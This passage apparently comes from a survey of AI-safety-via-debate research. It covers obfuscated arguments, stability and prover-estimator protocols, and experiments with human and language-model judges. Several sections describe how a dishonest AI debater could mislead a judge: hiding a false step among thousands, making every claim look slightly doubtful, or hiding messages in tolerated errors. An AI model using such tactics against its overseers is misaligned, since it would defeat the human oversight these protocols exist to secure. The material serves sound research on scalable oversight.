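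The number of questions for the judge grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is about 32 for a computation of 1,000 steps. The first rule can benefit from the protocol, but the second can't unless the computation has far more steps.

The number of questions doesn't grow with T, but it can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires the judge to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, which takes about 20 million human answers. The proof was meant to establish a growth rate, and less cautious constants would require far fewer answers. But with 100 answers, chance alone would typically move the result by about 4 percentage points, so Alice could often misstate a probability by that much. Holland and colleagues used the same kind of tolerance for small errors to hide messages in a debate.

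Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a related condition to do without Bob. They require the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1 per cent, a lone debater has to falsify more than 1 per cent of the answers to change the output. In the simplest case, checking 300 answers at random would then find a false one about 95 per cent of the time. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the debater also has to commit to its answers with checksums, short summaries that make the answers hard to change afterwards.

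No such method can work for every computation that relies on an oracle. If the output depends on every answer being right, a judge facing a lone debater has to check them all. Bob helps most in this case, because he can point to the one wrong answer. When human answers are partly random, however, debate also needs a computation that isn't too sensitive to errors, and Bob helps less.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The objection about ability is weak against doubly-efficient debate, because the honest debater only has to carry out M and can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The objection about truthfulness is stronger, because the theorem shows only that an honest debater would have a winning strategy, and training still has to produce that debater.

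### Can people judge every step?

In a post on human error in debate, Irving says the theoretical models assume that running M in full would give a safe answer but take too many resources. Doubly-efficient debate limits how much human judgement is needed, but M must still be short enough for the debaters to write out.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a general argument that a suitable M exists. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate both human judgement and an AI system's work with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version of the AI system's work made of steps a human can judge should therefore take only polynomially more steps than the original.

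But a polynomial number of steps can be enormous. If the human version takes n^100 steps where the AI system takes n, ten steps become 10^100, more than any computer could write out. Even squaring turns a million steps into a trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the human version of a rule of thumb learned from training data might need about as many steps as there are items in the dataset.

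The thesis also doesn't supply what debate needs, which is a procedure M whose result people have reason to trust. A person can check any single multiplication inside a neural network, so a list of all its multiplications would be a human-judgeable record of what it did. For a network that examines medical scans, the list could prove that the network classified a tumour as benign, but not that the classification was correct.

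The caffeine review nearly meets this requirement because researchers already do reviews in explicit steps. Even there, a model might have learned from thousands of papers which trials tend not to replicate. Under the researcher's plan, Alice could leave out such a trial only by pointing to a flaw that people would recognise.

### The price of avoiding obfuscation

In the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, Alice could say that a huge range of numbers contained no divisor. If a human must be able to judge every step, she has to write out each division in the range. A complete search would take about 10^308 divisions, so she could never submit the argument. Any argument she can finish is short enough for Bob to check in full, so he will find any false step.

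The primality test behind Bob's argument needs only a few thousand multiplications, so he can write it out. But if an honest debater's only argument is too long to write out, the rule excludes it just as it excludes Alice's.

Doubly-efficient debate also reduces only the judge's work, because each debater must still carry out the entire human-judgeable computation. Recursive debate was meant to avoid this by having Alice explain only the disputed step. Li and colleagues accordingly describe doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems than the recursive protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose guarantees require arguments that hold despite small errors in their parts.

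## Stability: arguments that survive errors in their parts

Obfuscated arguments work because one false step among thousands can be enough to support a false conclusion. To prevent this, doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step. She could write much less if the rules accepted only arguments whose conclusions would still hold if a few steps were false. To defend a false conclusion with such an argument, she would need many false steps, and Bob could find one by checking a few at random.

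### How many parts have to be wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). Suppose Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and the answer to each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The split is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for every ε and however the errors depend on each other. If ρ is 4, for example, answers that are each 99 per cent reliable give a conclusion that is at least 96 per cent reliable.

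Many aggregators only count the true subclaims. For these, ρ is the number of true subclaims divided by the fewest that would have to be false to overturn the conclusion. The table gives examples with 99 subclaims.

| Aggregator | True subclaims | Errors needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| A majority must be true | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| A majority must be true | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
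| A majority must be true | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| At least one must be true | 99 | 99 | 1 |

If a conclusion depends on all 99 answers being true, reversing one at random makes the conclusion wrong every time, even though each answer is wrong only one time in 99. If the conclusion depends on a majority and 66 of the 99 answers support it, 17 of those 66 would have to be reversed to overturn it. Choosing the 17 at random would make each of the 66 wrong about a quarter of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues round this case to ρ = 4. Similarly, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be flawed before the majority changed.

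A majority of 50 follows the same rule as a majority of 66 but is far less stable, so ρ depends on the answers as well as the aggregator.

### Hiding a lie and searching for it

Complexity theorists already knew ρ as *fractional block sensitivity*. A block of subclaims is sensitive if reversing all their answers together would overturn the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is roughly the number of separate sensitive blocks in an argument, and so the number of places to hide a lie.

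To calculate it, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B, and make the total weight as large as possible without putting too much on any one subclaim. This is a linear program:

- Maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B.
- For every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i must add up to at most 1.
- No weight may be negative.

Suppose six of nine studies support a conclusion that needs a majority. Two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn it. You can sort the six into three pairs and give each pair a weight of 1, which gives ρ = 3. Weights can also be fractions. If seven studies support the conclusion, three would have to be wrong to overturn it, and ρ is 7/3.

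The weights also describe the worst set of errors. If someone reverses each block with probability w_B × ε, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, but the conclusion is wrong with probability ρ × ε.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual describes the search for the lie. It gives each subclaim a weight t_i of zero or more and minimises the total weight, provided the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. With six supporting studies, each gets a weight of 1/2, and the total is again 3. If Bob picks one subclaim to check, choosing each with probability t_i/ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one in any given sensitive block. With the six studies, he picks one at random and has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a flawed one if the conclusion is false.

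Bob should check some subclaims more often than others. Suppose all nine studies use the same dataset, and the conclusion also requires that dataset to be genuine. That subclaim gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ to 4. Bob should then check the dataset a quarter of the time and each of the six studies an eighth of the time. If he chose evenly among the seven subclaims, he would catch a lie about the dataset only one time in seven.

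### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary debate, Bob has to say which subclaim is false. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob (the estimator) only gives probabilities, and Alice (the prover) has to say where those probabilities are wrong.

Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
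2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator turns it into 1 (true) or 0 (false). If this result is above Bob's earlier probability and Alice said "too low", she gains the difference. If she said "too high", she loses it. The reverse applies if the result is below his probability.
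5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.

The judge's answer replaces the random draw at the bottom of the debate. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate gives the judge the evidence, so Alice can't adapt it to the branch she has reached.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. The reward from the judge's check counts in full, the previous round's reward is multiplied by 1/ρ, the one before that by 1/ρ², and so on. Alice also gets a small opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

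Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a majority of nine studies are sound. Six of them are, so ρ = 3, and there is one round of splitting. Bob wants her to lose and gives the claim a probability of only 10 per cent. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then tells the truth about the studies, his two statements conflict and she collects the difference. To avoid this, he can claim a 90 per cent chance that one of three pairs of studies is flawed, which makes each of the six studies 70 per cent likely to be sound. Alice picks one, says 70 per cent is too low, and the judge confirms that the study is sound. The table shows her average rewards.

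| Bob's strategy | Opening | Consistency | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 10 per cent, then tells the truth | 0.011 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Says 10 per cent and stays consistent | 0.011 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| The same, but all of 12 studies must be sound | 0.011 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.086 |

With six of nine studies, Bob loses 0.2 by lying either way. In the last row, Alice claims that all 12 studies are sound, which is also true, but the rewards are still set for ρ = 3. Bob can spread his doubt across the studies, giving each a 92.5 per cent chance of being sound, and Alice then earns less than she would if Bob were honest. The protocol therefore doesn't guarantee her a reward for a true answer that depends on every part.

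### What each side can guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable. This is the completeness half of the theorem, and it holds no matter how much computing power Bob has.

The soundness half does not require stability. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to her accuracy times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error, η. If she answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, she gets at most 60 per cent of what an always-honest Alice could guarantee herself, plus η. This limit applies to her average over many questions, so she may still do well on a particular question she answers falsely.

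Bob can achieve this without locating the flaw. Suppose a program fails its final test, so both debaters know that one of its ten functions is wrong, but neither knows which. Alice claims all ten are right. Bob says that exactly one is wrong and that each is 90 per cent likely to be right. If Alice picks a function and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so her average gain is zero.

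This relies on *indistinguishability*, which means that no test Alice could run can distinguish, on average, a set of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities from the true set. If Alice could tell which functions were likely to work, she could beat Bob's 90 per cent, but Bob could use the same test to improve his probabilities. In the proof, Bob starts by treating all combinations as equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's tests distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, he adjusts them towards the truth, and the proof shows that he needs only a limited number of adjustments.

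Nobody could carry out this procedure on a hard problem, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The procedure proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find him.

Bob may also be very large. His size grows as q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because he needs a probability for each of 2^q combinations and must take account of Alice's tests on them. This factor is about 164,000 for five subclaims, nearly 11 billion for ten, and about 10^91 for 99. His size also grows with 1/η², and the error η must be much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest answers.

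Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. Five supporting studies are enough to give ρ = 5/3, so some stable arguments are small enough to fit this assumption, but a majority of 99 papers is not. The largest savings come from splits where q is much bigger than ρ, and this bound on Bob's size is useless for those splits.

In the theorem, Bob chooses his strategy after seeing Alice's, which makes the debate a *Stackelberg game*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If the debaters can't find stable arguments that they know how to support, Alice's average reward stays below a known level, so developers could tell that training had not worked.

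### The corrected theorem

The original theorem, from June 2025, was wrong. Its definition of stability used *conditional* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The July 2026 version uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors.

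The two definitions differ on the argument that your passport is in none of ten drawers. Suppose all ten of its claims are true, but Bob says the passport is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. His marginal probability for each claim is only 10 points too low, but his probability for the tenth, given the other nine, is 100 points too low. Unlike a definition that covers only small conditional errors, the corrected definition includes this case, so it requires more of Alice's argument.

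Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post gives an example of a stable argument in which Bob is 90 per cent sure of each subclaim and should be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion. Independent evidence can make a conclusion more certain than its subclaims. If three studies are each 90 per cent likely to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If their errors tend to occur together, a majority may be right only 85 per cent of the time. The corrected definition allows for errors that occur together, so it never assumes that combining subclaims reduces error.

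Using marginal probabilities also means that the judge doesn't need to decide whether pieces of evidence are independent, a difficulty that Brown-Cohen and Irving had raised. They had used a majority-vote method that goes back to John von Neumann to prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but they did not know whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent.

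### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first end-to-end training test of prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, and questions about long passages. Larger language models stood in for the judge.

The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy did not clearly improve from around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims became less relevant to the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent even though it had access to the passage.

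Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not just the size of the models. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a prover that barely changes in training has not had a chance to learn either honesty or obfuscation, and one that can't split a claim sensibly doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Guan and Hou also list model size and shallow debates as limitations, did not test hidden flaws, and say their results don't refute the protocol. The experiment does show that stable splits and well-calibrated probabilities may be hard to obtain even for reading comprehension.

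### Checking a subclaim at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It uses the dual program to choose what to check:

1. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the dual program. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

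After d rounds, a person judges the atomic claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

If Alice is defending a false conclusion, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Bob therefore has a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking a wrong answer. If he does, Alice is again defending a false claim in the next round. The chance of catching her over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d.

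Bob never has to know whether a subclaim is true. His choice depends only on how the subclaims support the conclusion, so Alice gains nothing by choosing ones that neither debater can assess. Bob does need to solve the linear program, which is easy for a majority vote but could be very hard for a complicated aggregator, because 99 subclaims can have up to 2^99 − 1 sensitive blocks. Li and colleagues assume a simple aggregator that everyone agrees on in advance.

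A tree with a width of 99, a depth of 3 and ρ = 4 at every split has 970,299 atomic claims. One run of the protocol catches a lie at least one time in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Each run needs one human judgement. Alice answers 297 subclaims per run, or about 56,000 in total, which is less than 6 per cent of the number of atomic claims.

If every subclaim must be true, ρ is 99, and the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run is only 1 in 970,299. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 2.9 million runs, which is three times as many judgements as checking every atomic claim once. The protocol avoids this by limiting ρ, so Alice loses if her argument exceeds the limit, even if everything she says is true.

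Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a worst-case guarantee. The chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d on each question, whatever Alice does. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. So Bob doesn't have to learn a new strategy whenever Alice changes hers, which should make training easier. But an honest Alice still has to know the answer to any subclaim Bob might pick.

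Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. This extends their limit for obfuscated arguments, where m checks may lower the chance of accepting a false argument with N steps by only m/N. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the limit is m/ρ^d.

To be right 95 per cent of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, Bob and the judge must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions between them. For the tree above, that is 58, so 190 runs is only about three times the minimum. The bound includes Bob's questions, so it does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question after Bob has gone through everything. The bound assumes that no two atomic claims are checked by the same question.

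### Which real arguments are stable?

Reviews of scientific evidence are the most promising case, because a conclusion with plenty of support can still hold when some of the studies are bad. The conclusion may also depend on decisions that affect every study, such as how to search for papers or which statistical model to use. A few such decisions are tolerable. If five of them must all be right, ρ is 5 at that split. If one of the five depends on a majority with ρ = 4, Bob's chance of catching a lie over the two levels is still at least one in 20.

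Stability does not make the aggregator correct. Suppose 66 of 99 published papers find that a drug works, but most studies that found no effect were never published. Every subclaim about the published papers could be true, and the majority could be very stable, even though the drug does nothing. Someone still has to judge whether a majority of published papers is good evidence.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Splitting a proof in half at each stage doesn't help. Each split has ρ = 2, and after 20 splits the chance of catching an error is about one in a million, the same as checking one of the proof's million steps at random. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and using prover-estimator debate for other claims.

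This seems sensible for arguments that divide neatly, but many practical ones don't. A contract, an engineering design or a plan for handling dangerous material can depend on dozens of judgements that nobody can formalise, and an error in any one of them could ruin it. Li and colleagues say people should be very suspicious of arguments that are so sensitive to the fuzzy judgements they combine. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust an argument, but the argument may be the only one available for a true conclusion.

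For code, ρ depends on what Alice claims. If she says a program gives the right output on all 1,000 test inputs, ρ is 1,000. If she says it does so on at least 900, and the true number is 970, then 71 of those results would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is about 14. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that Alice should support her code with many tests, so that Bob can trust the code as a whole without being sure of any one test.

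That works for a program that only needs to be right most of the time, but in security an attacker can choose the one input that fails. A claim that a system blocks every known attack is as unstable as a proof. The opposite claim, that one particular attack gets through, has ρ = 1, since only the answer about that attack matters. These protocols are therefore much better suited to showing that a system is insecure than that it is secure.

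### Should the 2025 result change minds?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title were a bit misleading. The July 2026 version kept the title but used the weaker word "mitigate" in its abstract.

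Barnes originally asked how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from an obfuscated one, and she said the new protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. As she understood the 2025 definition, it ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, but the guaranteed reward shrinks as the errors grow.

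Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked Barnes why she didn't see this result as a bigger advance. It shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness, which he thought would be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem this way. Pfau also wondered whether she doubted that a limited-size Bob would be useful in practice if the proof showed only that one exists.

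Prover-estimator debate gives judges a way to identify and reject suspicious arguments without relying on intuition. But it penalises unstable arguments even when they are honest, so it helps only if debaters can usually find stable arguments for what they know.

Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggested testing this idea with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence would look like in that case.

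Barnes also hoped for a protocol that accepts a large, unstable argument when the debaters could quickly find the flawed branch if there were one. Mathematicians can often find the flaw in a proof quickly, because their concepts let them see whether a lemma is right. Li and colleagues' lower bound does not rule out such a protocol, because it assumes that Bob can learn about atomic claims only by asking people. This assumption leaves out any expertise that would help him find the flaw.

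### Opening the black box

The lower bound also treats human judgement as a black box. A protocol can do much better when it uses information about how an oracle produces its answers. The *low-degree* protocol of Chen and colleagues needs only one question to the oracle, even if the conclusion depends on every answer being right.

It works for oracles whose answers follow a polynomial of limited degree, which is the highest power in its formula. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree on at most D inputs. If D is a million and there are 2^128 possible inputs, a random input will fail to reveal a difference less than once in 10^32 tries. The protocol has four steps:

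1. A single debater commits to two polynomials, one that encodes all the questions in the computation and one that encodes the answers.
2. The debater gives a cryptographic proof that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks a random input, and the debater reveals the value of both polynomials there.
4. The judge asks the oracle one question to check that the two values match.

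A false answer anywhere makes the second polynomial differ from the correct one almost everywhere, so the error can't be hidden in one place. The guarantee applies only to debaters with limited computing power, because a debater with enough power could break the cryptography.

The random input usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A database can still give an answer, because a standard method extends its entries to a polynomial, but a person can't say how sound a study is at a point between two studies. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving made the related point that extending a problem this way would always create plenty of independent evidence, but the theorem also requires Alice to know the answers to the new questions.

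Chen and colleagues' other protocols require a robust computation. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single split, robustness is a special case of a low ρ in which every answer gets the same weight. In the case of the studies that share a dataset, ρ is only 4, but the argument isn't robust because one wrong answer about the dataset overturns the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to make fragile tasks more robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional wrong answers, but it doesn't stop a conclusion from depending on every question. They leave open how to formalise the idea and how to verify a task when the judge can't describe the computation that would solve it.

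Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open up human judgement fully, since that would mean reading the code that produces it, but they hope a weaker relaxation could still help. Chen and colleagues describe their low-degree protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. A developer does have the code of a model trained to predict people's verdicts, so a protocol could in principle prove what that model would output. Finding out whether people would give the same verdicts still requires asking them.

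## Whether judges settle the claims that reach them

The proofs about debate treat the judge's answer to an atomic claim as correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and how many they make depends on the kind of claim, what they know and what they can look up.

### What makes a claim atomic

An atomic claim can still be hard to judge. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up part of their score to continue, so a debate ended when neither was willing to. A dishonest debater has no reason to continue past a claim that the judge will get wrong. The honest debater then has to give up score to continue, and has to know how to split the claim so that it is easier to judge.

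Whether a claim is atomic depends on the judge. It is atomic if the judge, with the time and tools available, gets such claims right so often that splitting them further wouldn't help. For example, "999,997 is prime" is atomic for a judge with a computer, but not for one with a pencil and ten seconds.

Suppose an AI system recommends that a town replace the water mains under its high street. A debate about the plan could end at any of these claims:

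- The mains date from 1962.
- The pitting in this photograph means that the pipe will probably burst within ten years.
- Leaks have become frequent.
- Preventing the leaks is worth closing the high street for six months.

Anyone can look up a date in a council's records, but a true claim may not appear in any source the judge can consult. In one argument about three icebergs, Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose on one claim because the debater hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotes would be available. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

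Judging the claim about pitting takes expertise. An engineer who has seen hundreds of corroded pipes may recognise the pattern at once without being able to explain it to a layperson. The town could ask an engineer to judge, which would make the claim atomic again, but this stops working when the AI system knows more than any engineer.

Lay judges also have to be careful. Barnes and Christiano first recruited online workers, who judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them judges who could follow an argument but could not work out the answer alone.

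The claim "Leaks have become frequent" is vague. Cross-examination can make a debater choose between two meanings of a word, but "frequent" has no exact meaning for the debater to reveal. The debater could instead say that there were 14 leaks last year and five the year before, which the records can confirm. Someone still has to decide whether 14 is enough to support the plan.

Barnes and Christiano handled vagueness in the original physics questions by adding a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and told the debaters what a question meant. This person did not see the debate, so their answers could not favour either side.

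The claim about closing the high street is a value judgement. Li and colleagues' rule that the correct answer is whatever the judge says suits this claim better than the others, because the town wants to know what people prefer. But a resident and a shopkeeper may disagree, and the verdict then depends on which of them is the judge. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post argued that the same thing happens in politics and religion, where people with opposing worldviews will never agree that each step of an argument is valid, because each side's beliefs support one another.

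Experiments on judges' accuracy avoid value judgements because nobody can mark the answers right or wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) say they left out politically polarised topics because these often lack an objective ground truth. The other experiments described below also use questions with known answers, so they provide no direct evidence about value judgements.

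### When 98 per cent confidence is too low

In two of the honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters' answers at the lowest level differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100 versus 96 per cent), yet the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule helps to explain this. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9 per cent and the dishonest one gives it 96 per cent. The honest debater scores slightly better if the claim is true and much worse if it is false, and so has the higher expected score only if the claim is more than 98.9 per cent likely to be true. A judge who is 98 per cent sure of the claim should therefore favour the dishonest debater, even though the judge and the honest debater both think it is almost certainly true.

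These small differences matter when an argument has many parts. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, it has a 97 per cent chance of being true when each claim has a 99.9 per cent chance, but only a 29 per cent chance when each has a 96 per cent chance. The dishonest debater can therefore win by making every claim look slightly doubtful.

People can reach 99 per cent confidence about a date in a record or a short calculation. Reaching it is much harder for a claim about physics that they only partly understand. Experience with similar claims would help, but a judge would have to see about 75 of them turn out true, with no exceptions, before reasonably ruling out that only 96 per cent of such claims are true.

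### Questions about a hidden text

Most early experiments made questions hard for the judge by hiding the text that contained the answer. They often used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and a sequel with two turns. People who had read a passage wrote arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, and judges who had not read all of it chose between the answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, even with a second round, of counterarguments, but extracts from the passage did.

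Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*. The debaters were people who could see the passage and show the judge short quotes from it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. A program checked the debaters' quotes against the passage and marked the genuine ones. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

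These results are compatible, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who didn't, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with advice from a consultant who was often wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. The debates also differed in length and in the debaters' skill, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

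Quotes probably explain much of the gain. The judge can rely on a genuine quote without trusting the debater, as with the date in the council's records. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence. That helps a judge who can't read everything, but the gain doesn't show that debate helps judges assess an argument when they already have all the evidence.

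### Ten technologies and about 500 people

Carro and colleagues used topics that many people know little about, rather than a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false but plausible, about ten technologies and scientific developments such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

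About 500 people, recruited online, took part in five versions of the experiment. Each person chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers told people not to look anything up.

In two versions, people discussed the debate after reading it, either with other people or with two language models. They gave a second answer before the discussion, so until then they had done the same as the people who only read a debate. In another version, people answered a different question about the same technology after the debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

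| Version | People | Before | After debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is the only statistically significant change in the table after Carro and colleagues' correction for running many tests (p = 0.028). But this group happened to start about ten points below the others, and its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing between two statements.

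Still, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 54 people in this group who started with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer changed to the wrong one. If people had guessed again, those who started right and those who started wrong would have switched at about the same rate. Under consultancy the two rates were close, with 16 of 39 people changing from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong.

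Taken together, the 324 people in the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate improved from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers did not plan the comparison. About ten points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points in the headline result.

The evidence for two of Carro and colleagues' other conclusions is weaker. They say that the benefit of debate appeared to transfer to related questions, but the 58.4 per cent in the last row was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). They also contrast debate with consultancy, and people did improve only after debate. But final accuracy differed by only nine points, and groups of 80 and 92 would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time even if the two methods worked equally well.

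Debate corrected only some of the mistakes, although people could often settle questions of this kind by searching the internet. In the supersonic example, one debater argued that the United States couldn't have banned something that did not functionally exist. The other pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. A judge who could look up Concorde would not need to weigh the two arguments.

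### Confidence and second opinions

Carro and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. People who were more confident after a debate were more often right, so a developer could discard the uncertain verdicts. But people were at least 85 per cent confident in just over a quarter of their verdicts, and only 75 per cent of those verdicts were right. This is far below the 99 per cent that the physics debates often required.

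Confidence can also increase without accuracy improving. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly. People who discussed a debate with others became more confident too, but their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

Voting looked more successful. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had seen debates into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains were statistically significant after correction.

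These results don't add much independent evidence, because they come from the same people as the results for individuals. Voting also exaggerates changes in accuracy around 50 per cent. If three people vote independently, the majority is right 43 per cent of the time when each person is right 45 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when each is right 60 per cent. The 216 people improved by 13 points as individuals, while their majorities improved by 19. Voting is still worth using when judges are usually right and make different mistakes, but it makes the result worse if most judges share a misconception.

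### Language models as judges

A person can't judge every debate in training, so a model would have to judge most of them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped weaker models acting as judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the debaters had no such text, judges did not consistently do better after a debate than when they answered the question directly.

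Carro and colleagues found a similar mixture. They gave eight models the same pairs of statements that the human judges saw, and showed the models each debate in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
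| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

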